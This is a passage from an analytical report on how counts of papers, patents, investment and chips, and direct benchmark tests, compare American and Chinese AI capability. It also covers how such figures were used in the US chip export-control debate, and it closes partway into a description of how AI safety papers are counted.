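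The American lead in computing power is solid, but estimates of its size vary widely. The ownership figures imply that the five American companies have about 13 times as much as all Chinese companies. Using ChinaTalk's total for China, and assuming that those five companies own all the rented chips, reduces the lead to a little under 5 times. At the top of ChinaTalk's range it would be about 2.6 times, though this ratio still leaves out American owners such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave.

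All of these estimates stop at the end of 2025. The world's AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If it kept that pace through 2026, about 70% of the total at the end of that year would be too new to appear in any of them.

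## How well do these counts track which country has the most capable AI?

Papers, patents, money and chips are inputs to AI work or products of it, but none of them measures how good the AI is. A country's AI capability is what its best models can do. This is different from its capacity to build better models later, which depends on its chips, money and engineers, and from the use of AI across its economy. The United States has the strongest models, but it ranks 24th in the world for generative AI use, at 28.3% of its people, according to Stanford HAI. In the United Arab Emirates, whose models are far weaker, 54% of people use generative AI.

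Break-even errors show whether mistakes in a database could have put the wrong country first. Comparing results from direct tests of models with the counts shows how closely the counts track capability.

### How large an error would change the order?

A gap between countries could come from spurious records as well as missing ones. China's lead in AI papers would disappear if about 59% of its counted papers were spurious (1 − 18,800 / 45,800). China's private investment would match the American total if Quid were recording only about 4% of it.

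A comparison is robust if the break-even error is far larger than any error researchers have found, and fragile if the break-even error is within the range they have found.

| Comparison | As counted | Error that would make the two equal | Evidence on the actual error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | China 45,800, US 18,800 | 59% of China's papers are spurious | 36% flagged in cancer research, probably less in AI | Robust |
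| AI citations, 2024 | China 20.6%, US 12.6% | 39% of China's citations should not count | Discounting home bias removes 28% from China and 25% from the US | Fairly robust |
| Private investment, 2025 | US $285.9bn, China $12.4bn | Quid catches 4% of Chinese investment | English-language sources catch 56–58% of Zero2IPO's total | Robust |
| AI computing power, end of 2025 | Five US companies 13, China 1 | Ownership data catch 8% of China's | They catch about 41% | Robust |
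| AI patent grants, 2024 | China 97,990, US 15,920 | 84% of China's patents should not count | Over 90% of Chinese applications are never filed abroad | Robust only if home patents count |
| Notable models, 2025 | US 59, China 35 | The list misses 24 Chinese models | Unknown | Uncertain |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | US 46, China 41 | Five more Chinese papers | Hong Kong's 15 papers are counted separately | Fragile |
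| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | Britain 172, China 161 | Quid catches 6% fewer Chinese companies than British ones | Database labels missed about 73% of Chinese AI companies in CSET's test | Fragile |

The United States' five-paper lead over China in the top 100 is weak evidence, because moving one paper from the United States to China narrows the gap by two. Reassigning three papers this way would put China ahead by 44 to 43.

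The last row is probably wrong as well as fragile. Stanford HAI counts fewer newly funded AI companies in China than in Britain for all of 2025, but Zero2IPO recorded nearly 600 Chinese AI deals in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Rankings further down the investment table are also fragile. In 2025, France received $4.36 billion and Canada $4.28 billion, a difference of $80 million, which is only slightly more than that year's average AI round of $66.5 million.

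Each break-even error assumes that the rest of the count is right, but several errors can add up. The assumptions least favourable to China about papers with no known country gave it 25.5% of AI papers and the United States 18.4%. Removing 36% of the Chinese papers and 2% of the American ones as fakes would leave 16.3% and 18.0%, putting the United States ahead. Both assumptions are deliberately harsh on China, and neither allows for the Chinese-language papers that OpenAlex lacks. If OpenAlex holds only about half of China's papers, adding the rest would put China well ahead again.

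A robust comparison also establishes only the order of the countries, not the size of the gap between them. China's lead in papers could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4:1 to about 5:1. The comparisons of papers and investment are both robust but put different countries first, so at least one must be a bad guide to capability.

### Testing the models directly

The most quoted direct comparison is Stanford HAI's finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. In July, the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%, also as the lowest on record. The March and July figures must come from different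 rankings, because 6% could not be a record low in a ranking that had shown 2.7% four months earlier.

The percentage gap between two models also depends on where the scale's zero is set. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest Chinese models, scored 145.3, a gap of 5.7%. If Epoch AI had set the two reference scores at 30 and 50 instead, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max would have scored 54.0 and 45.3, a gap of 16%.

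The gap between countries is better measured in time. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI calculated how long ago the best American score was no higher than that day's best Chinese score, treating scores within one point as equal. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the top of the index in that period was American. By December 2025, no Chinese model had outscored o3, which OpenAI released that April.

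A lag measured in months can shrink even when the gap in ability does not. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average, but by 8 points, almost as much as the 9 points between Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3 Pro. The frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, so a four-month lag suggests that progress at the frontier had sped up.

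### What the US government's tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that model i solves task j is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI (2026) used results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks to place DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimates the abilities that best fit all the results, scaled so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

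Yet on some individual tests the two look almost equal:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school competition maths) | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78% | 44% |
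| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |

The maths and science tests are too easy to separate strong models, because scores can't go above 100%. Developers can also train on public tests, which might explain why DeepSeek's model does worse on the two private ones. But the largest gap is on the hacking challenges, which are public, so whether a test is private can't fully explain the gaps.

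DeepSeek's measured lag behind American models changes by half a year depending on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, its model was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and found the model about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, and outsiders can't rerun PortBench. But Epoch AI's index, which is independent of CAISI, gives a similar average lag, although the two share some public benchmarks.

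China's next leading model, GLM-5.2, came closer. The Beijing company Z.ai released it in June 2026, and it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an overall lag of six months. In hacking skills it matched a model from February, a lag of four months. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as close to that of Anthropic's much newer Opus 4.8.

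### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and for a few weeks many people thought China had closed the gap with the United States. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at building the visible parts of websites. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that it came third, behind those two models, in the overall ranking of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Fable 5 had come out in June, so on that ranking China was weeks behind. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who concluded that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap no longer held.

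Kimi K3's results on other tests were less impressive. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, but beat Fable 5 on only 12. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests.

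*On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* argues that Kimi K3 looks better on benchmarks than in practical use. It also notes that an unofficial estimate of the model's score on Epoch AI's index falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking, behind new American models.

| Chinese model | Tests | Approximate lag |
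|---|---|---|
| Best model on each day, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI's index | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own selection | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, all subjects | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, all subjects | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, hacking only | 4 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis ranking | weeks |

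In a 2026 report, CNAS put China 3 to 12 months behind the United States, a range that covers most of these results. China's lag in 2026 is most likely several months, shrinking when a Chinese company releases a big model and growing again when American companies respond.

### What the tests miss

Benchmarks also have coverage problems. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results, and warns that highly specialised models may score low even if they are excellent in their field. It also sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to the benchmarks. If so, its index makes the gap between the countries look smaller than it is.

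Language could have the opposite effect. Of the benchmarks that CAISI names, only MMMLU, a general knowledge test translated into several languages, is designed to test languages other than English. All three of its current maths tests are based on American school competitions. If a Chinese model were better than its rivals at drafting contracts in Chinese, CAISI's results would barely reflect it. Nobody has measured how much this matters.

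Small testing choices also affect comparisons. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's maths tests, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. The gap between countries can also depend on which American models the testers include. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected organisations, scored 57% on the Chrome test, while Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Ranking only publicly available models would exclude Mythos Preview and make the American lead look smaller.

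Some of China's measured AI capability may come from American models through distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted this way. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* accepts that distillation helped Kimi K3 but says it is far from the full explanation. Distilled abilities still belong in a comparison of capability because the model has them. Distillation matters more when comparing capacity, since a country can't overtake the leader by copying its models.

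### Would papers or funding have predicted this?

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a good test of these counts because few people expected it. An analyst with accurate counts for the year or so before would have seen that China had published about 2.5 times as many AI papers as the United States, while American AI companies had received about 12 times as much private investment.

DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, about three points below OpenAI's o1, which had come out a month earlier. That gap was about three months of progress at the time. Ranking the United States and China by investment therefore gave the right order but didn't show how close they were, and ranking them by papers gave the wrong order. Neither count would have identified DeepSeek, which barely appeared in the deal databases.

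Even the amount of computing power used for training would have been a poor guide. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and xAI's Grok 3, released a month later, about 3.5 × 10²⁶, nearly 90 times as many. Grok 3 scored 138.7, slightly less than R1. (The comparison flatters DeepSeek, because R1 works through a problem at length before answering and the tested version of Grok 3 does not. The figures also leave out the computing power spent on experiments.)

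Gaps in inputs look smaller when expressed as time. The world's AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a country with r times as much as another is ahead by roughly ln(r) / ln(3.3) years. The 13-fold American lead in the ownership data is equivalent to about 26 months, and the 5-fold lead after counting smuggled and rented chips to about 16. At the top of ChinaTalk's range for China, the lead is 2.6-fold, or about 10 months. All three are longer than the measured lag in capability. Chinese companies may use their chips more efficiently, or learn from American models and published research. A national total is also a poor guide to how many chips one company can put into one model.

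The counts do no better for other countries:

- **France** received $4.4 billion of private AI investment in 2025, about a third of China's total. Its best-known AI company, Mistral, released a model in May 2025 that scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, about ten months behind the frontier and below what R1 had scored in January. Here investment gets the order right.
- **South Korea** ranked only 12th for private investment, with $1.8 billion, but third for notable models, mostly thanks to LG, a large company that can pay for AI out of its own revenue.
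- **Britain** received $5.9 billion, more than any country except the United States and China. Whether it has a leading model depends on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Epoch AI's data label the company's models as both American and British, so Gemini 3 Pro, the top model of December 2025, puts Britain either level with the United States or far behind it.

Too few countries are near the frontier to test statistically which count best predicts capability. The counts and the direct tests both put the United States and China ahead of every other country. The counts are much less useful for judging which of the two is ahead, or by how much.

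### Composite rankings

Some organisations try to solve this problem by combining many counts into one score. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, for example, ranks countries using papers, citations, patents, notable models and private investment, among many other indicators, and lets users change how much weight each one gets. The usual method is to rescale every indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100, then take a weighted average:

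score = Σ wᵢ × 100 × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the country's figure on indicator i and wᵢ is the weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. A simplified version with five indicators, taking the lowest country as roughly zero on each, shows how much depends on the weights:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 41 | 100 |
| Citations | 61 | 100 |
| Patents | 16 | 100 |
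| Private investment | 100 | 4 |
| Notable models | 100 | 59 |
| **Average, equal weights** | **64** | **73** |
| **Average, double weight on investment and models** | **74** | **61** |

Either country can come first depending on how the counts are weighted, even if the databases contain no errors. The weights reflect an opinion about what matters, which a reader who sees only the final score may not notice.

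In a composite, inflated counts for the leading country also lower every other country's score. Removing the high estimate of fake papers leaves China's score for papers at 100, because it still has the most, but raises every other country's score, including the American score from 41 to 63.

A very large lead, by contrast, hides errors. American investment is so high that Britain scores 2 on the investment indicator and France 1.5. Tripling China's recorded investment would raise its average by less than two points, so the missing deals barely affect it.

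Averaging several indicators into a composite score cancels their errors only if those errors are unrelated. In the AI Index, the counts of papers, citations and top-100 papers all come from OpenAlex, so a Chinese journal missing from OpenAlex can lower China's score on all three. Adding more indicators from the same database makes the composite look more thorough but gives that database's faults more weight.

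## How have these figures been used in the debate over chip export controls?

A composite score can put either the United States or China first, depending on its weights. People arguing about policy often get the same effect by quoting one count and leaving out the others. This matters most in the debate over export controls, the mainly American rules that restrict which countries may obtain advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. A single source can provide figures for both sides. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* reports that China received most of the AI patents granted in 2024, but its headline also puts China behind the United States on investment.

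### The idea of an AI race

American officials often say the two countries are in an AI race. This is a stronger claim than saying both spend heavily on AI, because it implies that they want the same prize and that the first to reach it will keep an advantage.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gives the clearest official version of the argument in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report to Congress. The commissioners argue that a lead in key technologies, above all those that favour the first mover, will tip the balance of power. Their first recommendation was a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental task.

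China's government also wants to lead the world in AI, and in 2017 it set a target date of 2030. But its companies seem to give priority to getting AI adopted at home and abroad, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the same US commission, describes a feedback loop in which cheap, open Chinese models attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. If that is right, the two countries are partly competing for different things. Chips and frontier models matter most in a race to AGI, while patents and downloads are better measures of how widely a country's AI is spreading.

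People who agree on the figures can still draw opposite conclusions about controls. China's lead in papers could mean that the threat is growing and the controls should be tighter, or that the controls have failed and should go. The American lead in computing power could mean that the controls are working, or that the United States would be safe without them. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the data-centre company Introl, treats the data as a sign that controls have widened the American lead. *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls the controls counterproductive because they spurred China to build its own industry. Settling the question would require knowing how much AI China would have produced without controls, which no database records.

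### The commission that warned Congress in 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as its chair. In its final report in March 2021, the commission called China "an AI peer in many areas" (The Washington Times, 2021). It warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change (Axios, *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns*, 2021).

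The commission had access to publication counts. Its files, which the privacy group EPIC (2020) obtained under freedom-of-information law, include an outside report with chapters on China's AI papers, citations and patents. But the report's presence in the files is weak evidence that the commission relied on it.

Paper counts were also in the news while the commission worked. Dai's *China’s AI research quickly catching up to US in this new metric* reported a March 2019 forecast by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit in Seattle. The institute expected China to pass the United States in the most-cited half of AI papers that year and in the most-cited tenth in 2020. The Star's *Researchers* (2019) noted that the institute rated many Chinese papers as medium or low quality. The forecast implied that the United States still led in the top tenth in 2019, but in CSET's data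 China had passed it three years earlier. If the forecast misled policymakers, it did so by making China look weaker than it was.

*Intellectual Property* (2021), a chapter of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's report, includes a chart showing 1.4 million patent applications in China in 2019 and 621,000 in the United States. Ten years earlier, the United States had led by 456,000 to 241,000. These totals cover all technologies, and the sources include CSET and the US patent office. The chapter describes China's total as approximately three times the American one, although its own figures give a ratio of 2.3 to 1.

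The chart includes caveats about the count of patent applications. It lists the subsidies, rewards and local quotas that encourage Chinese inventors to file, and a note explains that domestic applicants filed almost 90% of the applications in China, compared with 48% in the United States. The chart also gives totals under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which inventors use to seek protection in several countries. These were much closer, at 58,990 for China and 57,840 for the United States.

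The commission thought the volume of Chinese patent applications mattered "regardless of quality concerns". Every application adds to the prior art, the existing knowledge that examiners search to decide whether an invention is new, so a large number of Chinese filings makes American patents slower and harder to get. A corrected count would not have undone this argument, because even a worthless application is prior art. The commission asked the president for an executive order on intellectual property.

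The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence instead based its advice on chips on a measure of the technology itself, and wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. Its chapter *Technology Protection* made out-innovating competitors the dominant part of any strategy. Jodi Xu Klein of the *South China Morning Post* reported that the commission saw no need to end joint AI research or cut off all trade in technology.

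### Later reports, hearings and briefs

Papers and patents play an even smaller part in the 2024 chapter by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which compares American and Chinese AI in terms of chips, computing power, models and data. The commissioners mention China's growing research and patent output, but add that China still struggles to turn it into breakthroughs. They also quote two analysts, Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer, who say that many Chinese AI companies have trouble finding investment and computing power. In the chapter, China's lack of funding helps to explain the American lead, which the commissioners expect export controls to help preserve.

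The chapter reports that American multinationals in high-tech industries spent 240% more on research and development than Chinese firms in 2021, but only 80% more after an adjustment for wages. It also includes an estimate that about 60% of the funding for Chinese science and technology comes from government-related sources, once tax incentives and off-budget funds are counted.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for stricter enforcement of chip export controls because computing power supports both the economy and new military capabilities. It cites no counts of papers, patents or funding in support of the controls.

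In written testimony for a House hearing on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese researchers had made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. The figure came from a 2025 analysis by Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, and Chan used it to argue that distillation of American models could not fully explain China's progress. A count of people at one selective conference avoids most paper-mill articles and doesn't depend on Chinese journals, but "Chinese" can include researchers who work outside China. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* gives a similar count for 2022, in which 47% of the world's top AI researchers came from China but only 28% worked there.

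ITIF used more of these counts than any of the official documents did. Its *China 'Closing Gap' With West In AI* (2024) reported 234,000 Chinese AI papers and 172,000 American ones for 2017–2022, a Chinese lead of 1.4 to 1, well below the 2.4 to 3.4 to 1 in most other counts. ITIF warned that China discloses less than it used to, that definitions of an AI company vary, and that inventors file only 4% of Chinese AI patents in another country, compared with 32% of American ones. It compared the quality of the two countries' papers without considering how many Chinese-language papers its sources lacked.

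ITIF's count of companies is more doubtful. It used Crunchbase's AI category, which listed 1,944 companies for China and 9,500 for the United States. In CSET's test, Crunchbase had labelled only about a fifth of the Chinese AI companies as AI. If that rate still held, and Crunchbase labelled every American AI company, China would have almost 10,000, slightly more than the United States. This probably overstates China's relative position, since CSET's test was small and old and Crunchbase must miss some American companies too. Even so, the five-to-one gap in ITIF's count isn't very reliable.

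The investment figures are less affected by this problem, though ITIF's two sources give quite different ratios. Its Crunchbase figures for 2014–2024 are $605 billion for the United States and $86 billion for China, or about 7 to 1. The OECD figures for 2023 that ITIF cited as support are about $55 billion and just under $20 billion, or less than 3 to 1.

ITIF concluded that efforts to hold China back were unlikely to succeed, and that the United States should invest more and adopt AI faster. As evidence on the controls, it cited Chinese companies training models in public clouds and buying domestic systems such as Huawei's. The counts of papers and companies support the claim that China is a serious competitor, and an error in them would not affect its evidence on the controls.

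Daniel Hook of Digital Science used publication data similarly. According to Ellis, he credits China with more than 40% of global citation attention in AI, about twice the 20.6% in the AI Index, and treats DeepSeek as proof that China can innovate around American chip restrictions. The press release contains no warning about gaps in database coverage.

Some researchers design their counts to avoid these faults. NSDPI's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain*, a national-security brief from the University of Virginia, covers only researchers who have published in one of 15 top venues. This removes nearly all paper-mill articles, but it also leaves out everyone who publishes only in Chinese journals.

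| Source | Figure | Taken from | Limits mentioned | Used to argue for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2021 | Patent filings: China 1.4 million, US 621,000 | CSET, US patent office | Quality, subsidies, home filings | A national policy on intellectual property |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024 | R&D spending: US $806 billion, China $668 billion | OECD | Wages, off-budget state finance | A national AGI programme, among other things |
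| ITIF, 2024 | AI companies: US 9,500, China 1,944 | Crunchbase, through ETO | Definitions of an AI company | More American investment and adoption |
| Ellis, 2025 | China has over 40% of AI citation attention | Dimensions | None in the press release | Attention from governments |
| Chan, 2026 | Up to half of NeurIPS researchers are Chinese | Sheehan and Zhuang | None beside the figure | Taking Chinese innovation seriously |

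### Chinese and European uses

China's 2006 science plan included goals for patent filings and academic articles, and provincial and city governments later set their own patent quotas. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence complained that China was using the resulting totals to claim victory in innovation. American documents then cited the same totals as a sign of how fast China was advancing, so Chinese policy had partly produced the figures that alarmed American officials.

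European writers can cite either an American or a Chinese lead to argue that Europe should do more. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness pointed out that about 70% of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States. Portulans Institute's *China's Critical Technology Surge* (2025) starts with the growth of Chinese patent filings in AI, chips and quantum computing, then recommends ways for Europe to stay relevant. It describes China's position as a race towards parity "with caveats".

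### The chip rules and the reasons given for them

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls, which restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking tools. BIS justified the controls by saying that China used such technology to modernise its armed forces, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set the aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. That aim doesn't depend on who is ahead or by how much, so correcting a count of papers would not have changed it.

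A year later BIS tightened the rules. It added more kinds of chipmaking equipment and extended the licence requirements for them from China and Macau to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered the weights of some AI models. Its stated purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments.

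Policy on direct sales to China also changed several times. In 2025 the administration demanded licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, then let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy further, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of applications to sell certain advanced chips to China.

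Meanwhile, the unenforced rule had left doubts about Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Quartz (2026) reported suspicions that companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replied in guidance that exporters still needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated.

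Chinese companies could also rent chips in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to export chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

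Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the licence threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data centre or several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the licence requirement begins at roughly 760 H100s.

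In the rule's summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it wants to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models, and that there is a risk that buyers in the five named countries will pass chips on. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) adds that it should not be possible to evade existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules said "AI".

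Congress has been working on the same gap through three bills on where chips go and who uses them. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which covers renting chips through the cloud, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl. Members of the same Congress also introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are, and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales to China.

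The stated reasons for the rules and bills are military use, surveillance, access to computing power, the training of advanced models, and evasion. They don't include China's share of papers or its private investment. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission later cited China's "systematic and persistent evasion" of controls when it asked Congress to strengthen enforcement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*.

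If officials did want publication data relevant to these reasons, the topics of papers would be more useful than the number of papers. CSET's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* found that China's highly cited papers are concentrated in computer vision and in uses of AI for surveillance and industry, while the American ones lean towards new deep learning methods and AI ethics and safety.

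### Overreaction, complacency or decoration

Some commentators think that inflated counts make the West panic. In *Is the West falling behind in science?*, published on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith argues that China's lead in highly cited science looks less dramatic after allowing for home bias in citations and for China's population, which is about four times that of the United States. He concludes that policymakers shouldn't panic, but he still finds China's lead in materials science, chemistry and engineering undeniable and recommends more American funding for those fields.

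Others worry that the databases hide Chinese progress. Dan Wang, a technology analyst cited by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that many outsiders underestimate China because its innovative firms work in unglamorous manufacturing and sell cheaper goods in poorer countries. Gaps in data on Chinese-language papers and small funding rounds also make China's progress look smaller than it is.

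There is also some evidence that China's patents do more than inflate its totals. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a Stanford summary, describes a test that measured how much a company's share price rose on the day it received a patent, adjusted for wider market movements. In both China and the United States, AI patents raised the price more than other patents did. The test excludes patents held by universities and unlisted companies, and it compares AI patents only with other patents in the same country, so it doesn't show that a Chinese AI patent is worth as much as an American one.

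A more cynical view is that governments cite the counts to justify decisions they make on other grounds. BIS's Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries, fits this view well. It took effect on 29 September 2025, and BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November, as China agreed to license exports of rare earths and other minerals, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The minerals agreement could explain the reversal, but no measure of Chinese AI could have changed enough in six weeks to do so.

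The November 2026 rule also had an immediate political cause. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. BIS credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write.

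China's big decisions have also followed events more closely than statistics. Chinese commentators date their country's "Sputnik moment" to May 2017, when Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player of the board game Go. The State Council published its national AI plan two months later.

The argument that these figures are cited but have little influence on policy is stronger for individual rules than for the general political mood. Counts of papers and patents have appeared in newspapers, hearings and commission files for years, and may have helped persuade members of Congress that China was a rival worth restricting. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would be hard to separate from the effects of China's military growth or models like DeepSeek's.

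### Did a database error change any decision?

There is no direct evidence that a faulty figure changed a decision on chip export controls. The reasons BIS has given do not depend on paper counts, and the commission that relied most openly on a patent count knew the count's faults and made an argument that held despite them. The known errors also differ in direction. Paper mills and domestic citations make China look stronger, while missing journals, unlabelled companies and smuggled chips make it look weaker, so an official who used several figures would not have been consistently misled in one direction.

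This evidence is limited because governments don't always publish their real reasons, and intelligence assessments of Chinese AI are mostly secret. An internal memo that cites a faulty figure, or an official who admits to having relied on one, would be stronger evidence. Without that, it is a guess to claim either that bad data drove the controls or that it had no influence.

An error in chip data could more plausibly distort these rules than an error in paper counts. Epoch AI's ownership figures gave Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, but ChinaTalk's estimate was about 14% once it included smuggled and rented chips. Someone who saw only the first figure would have had less reason to worry about rented chips. But the government seems to have noticed the problem without the second figure. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was already warning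 in 2024, two years before the remote-access rule, that cloud computing could leak advanced computing power to China.

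## How complete are counts of AI safety research, and what policy arguments rest on them?

National counts also come up in the debate over whether to slow AI development, where the question is how much China works on AI safety, meaning research on keeping AI systems from causing harm or escaping human control. If China does very little, an American slowdown might only give China the lead. The main public count of safety papers, in ETO's Research Almanac, ranks China a clear second to the United States.

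### How ETO finds safety papers

No agreed list of safety papers exists, so ETO wrote its own definition, which includes robustness, unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment (getting a system to pursue what people actually want). Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers marked 256 of them again and agreed with the original label 75% of the time. Two people who each marked 31% of articles relevant at random would agree about 57% of the time, so 75% is less impressive than it sounds.

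ETO then wrote 83 rules of thumb, most of them keyword matches, and used them to roughly label the 2,806 articles and 15,000 others. It trained a simple statistical model on those labels. In testing, 73.1% of the papers the model tagged were about safety, and it tagged 79.8% of the safety papers.

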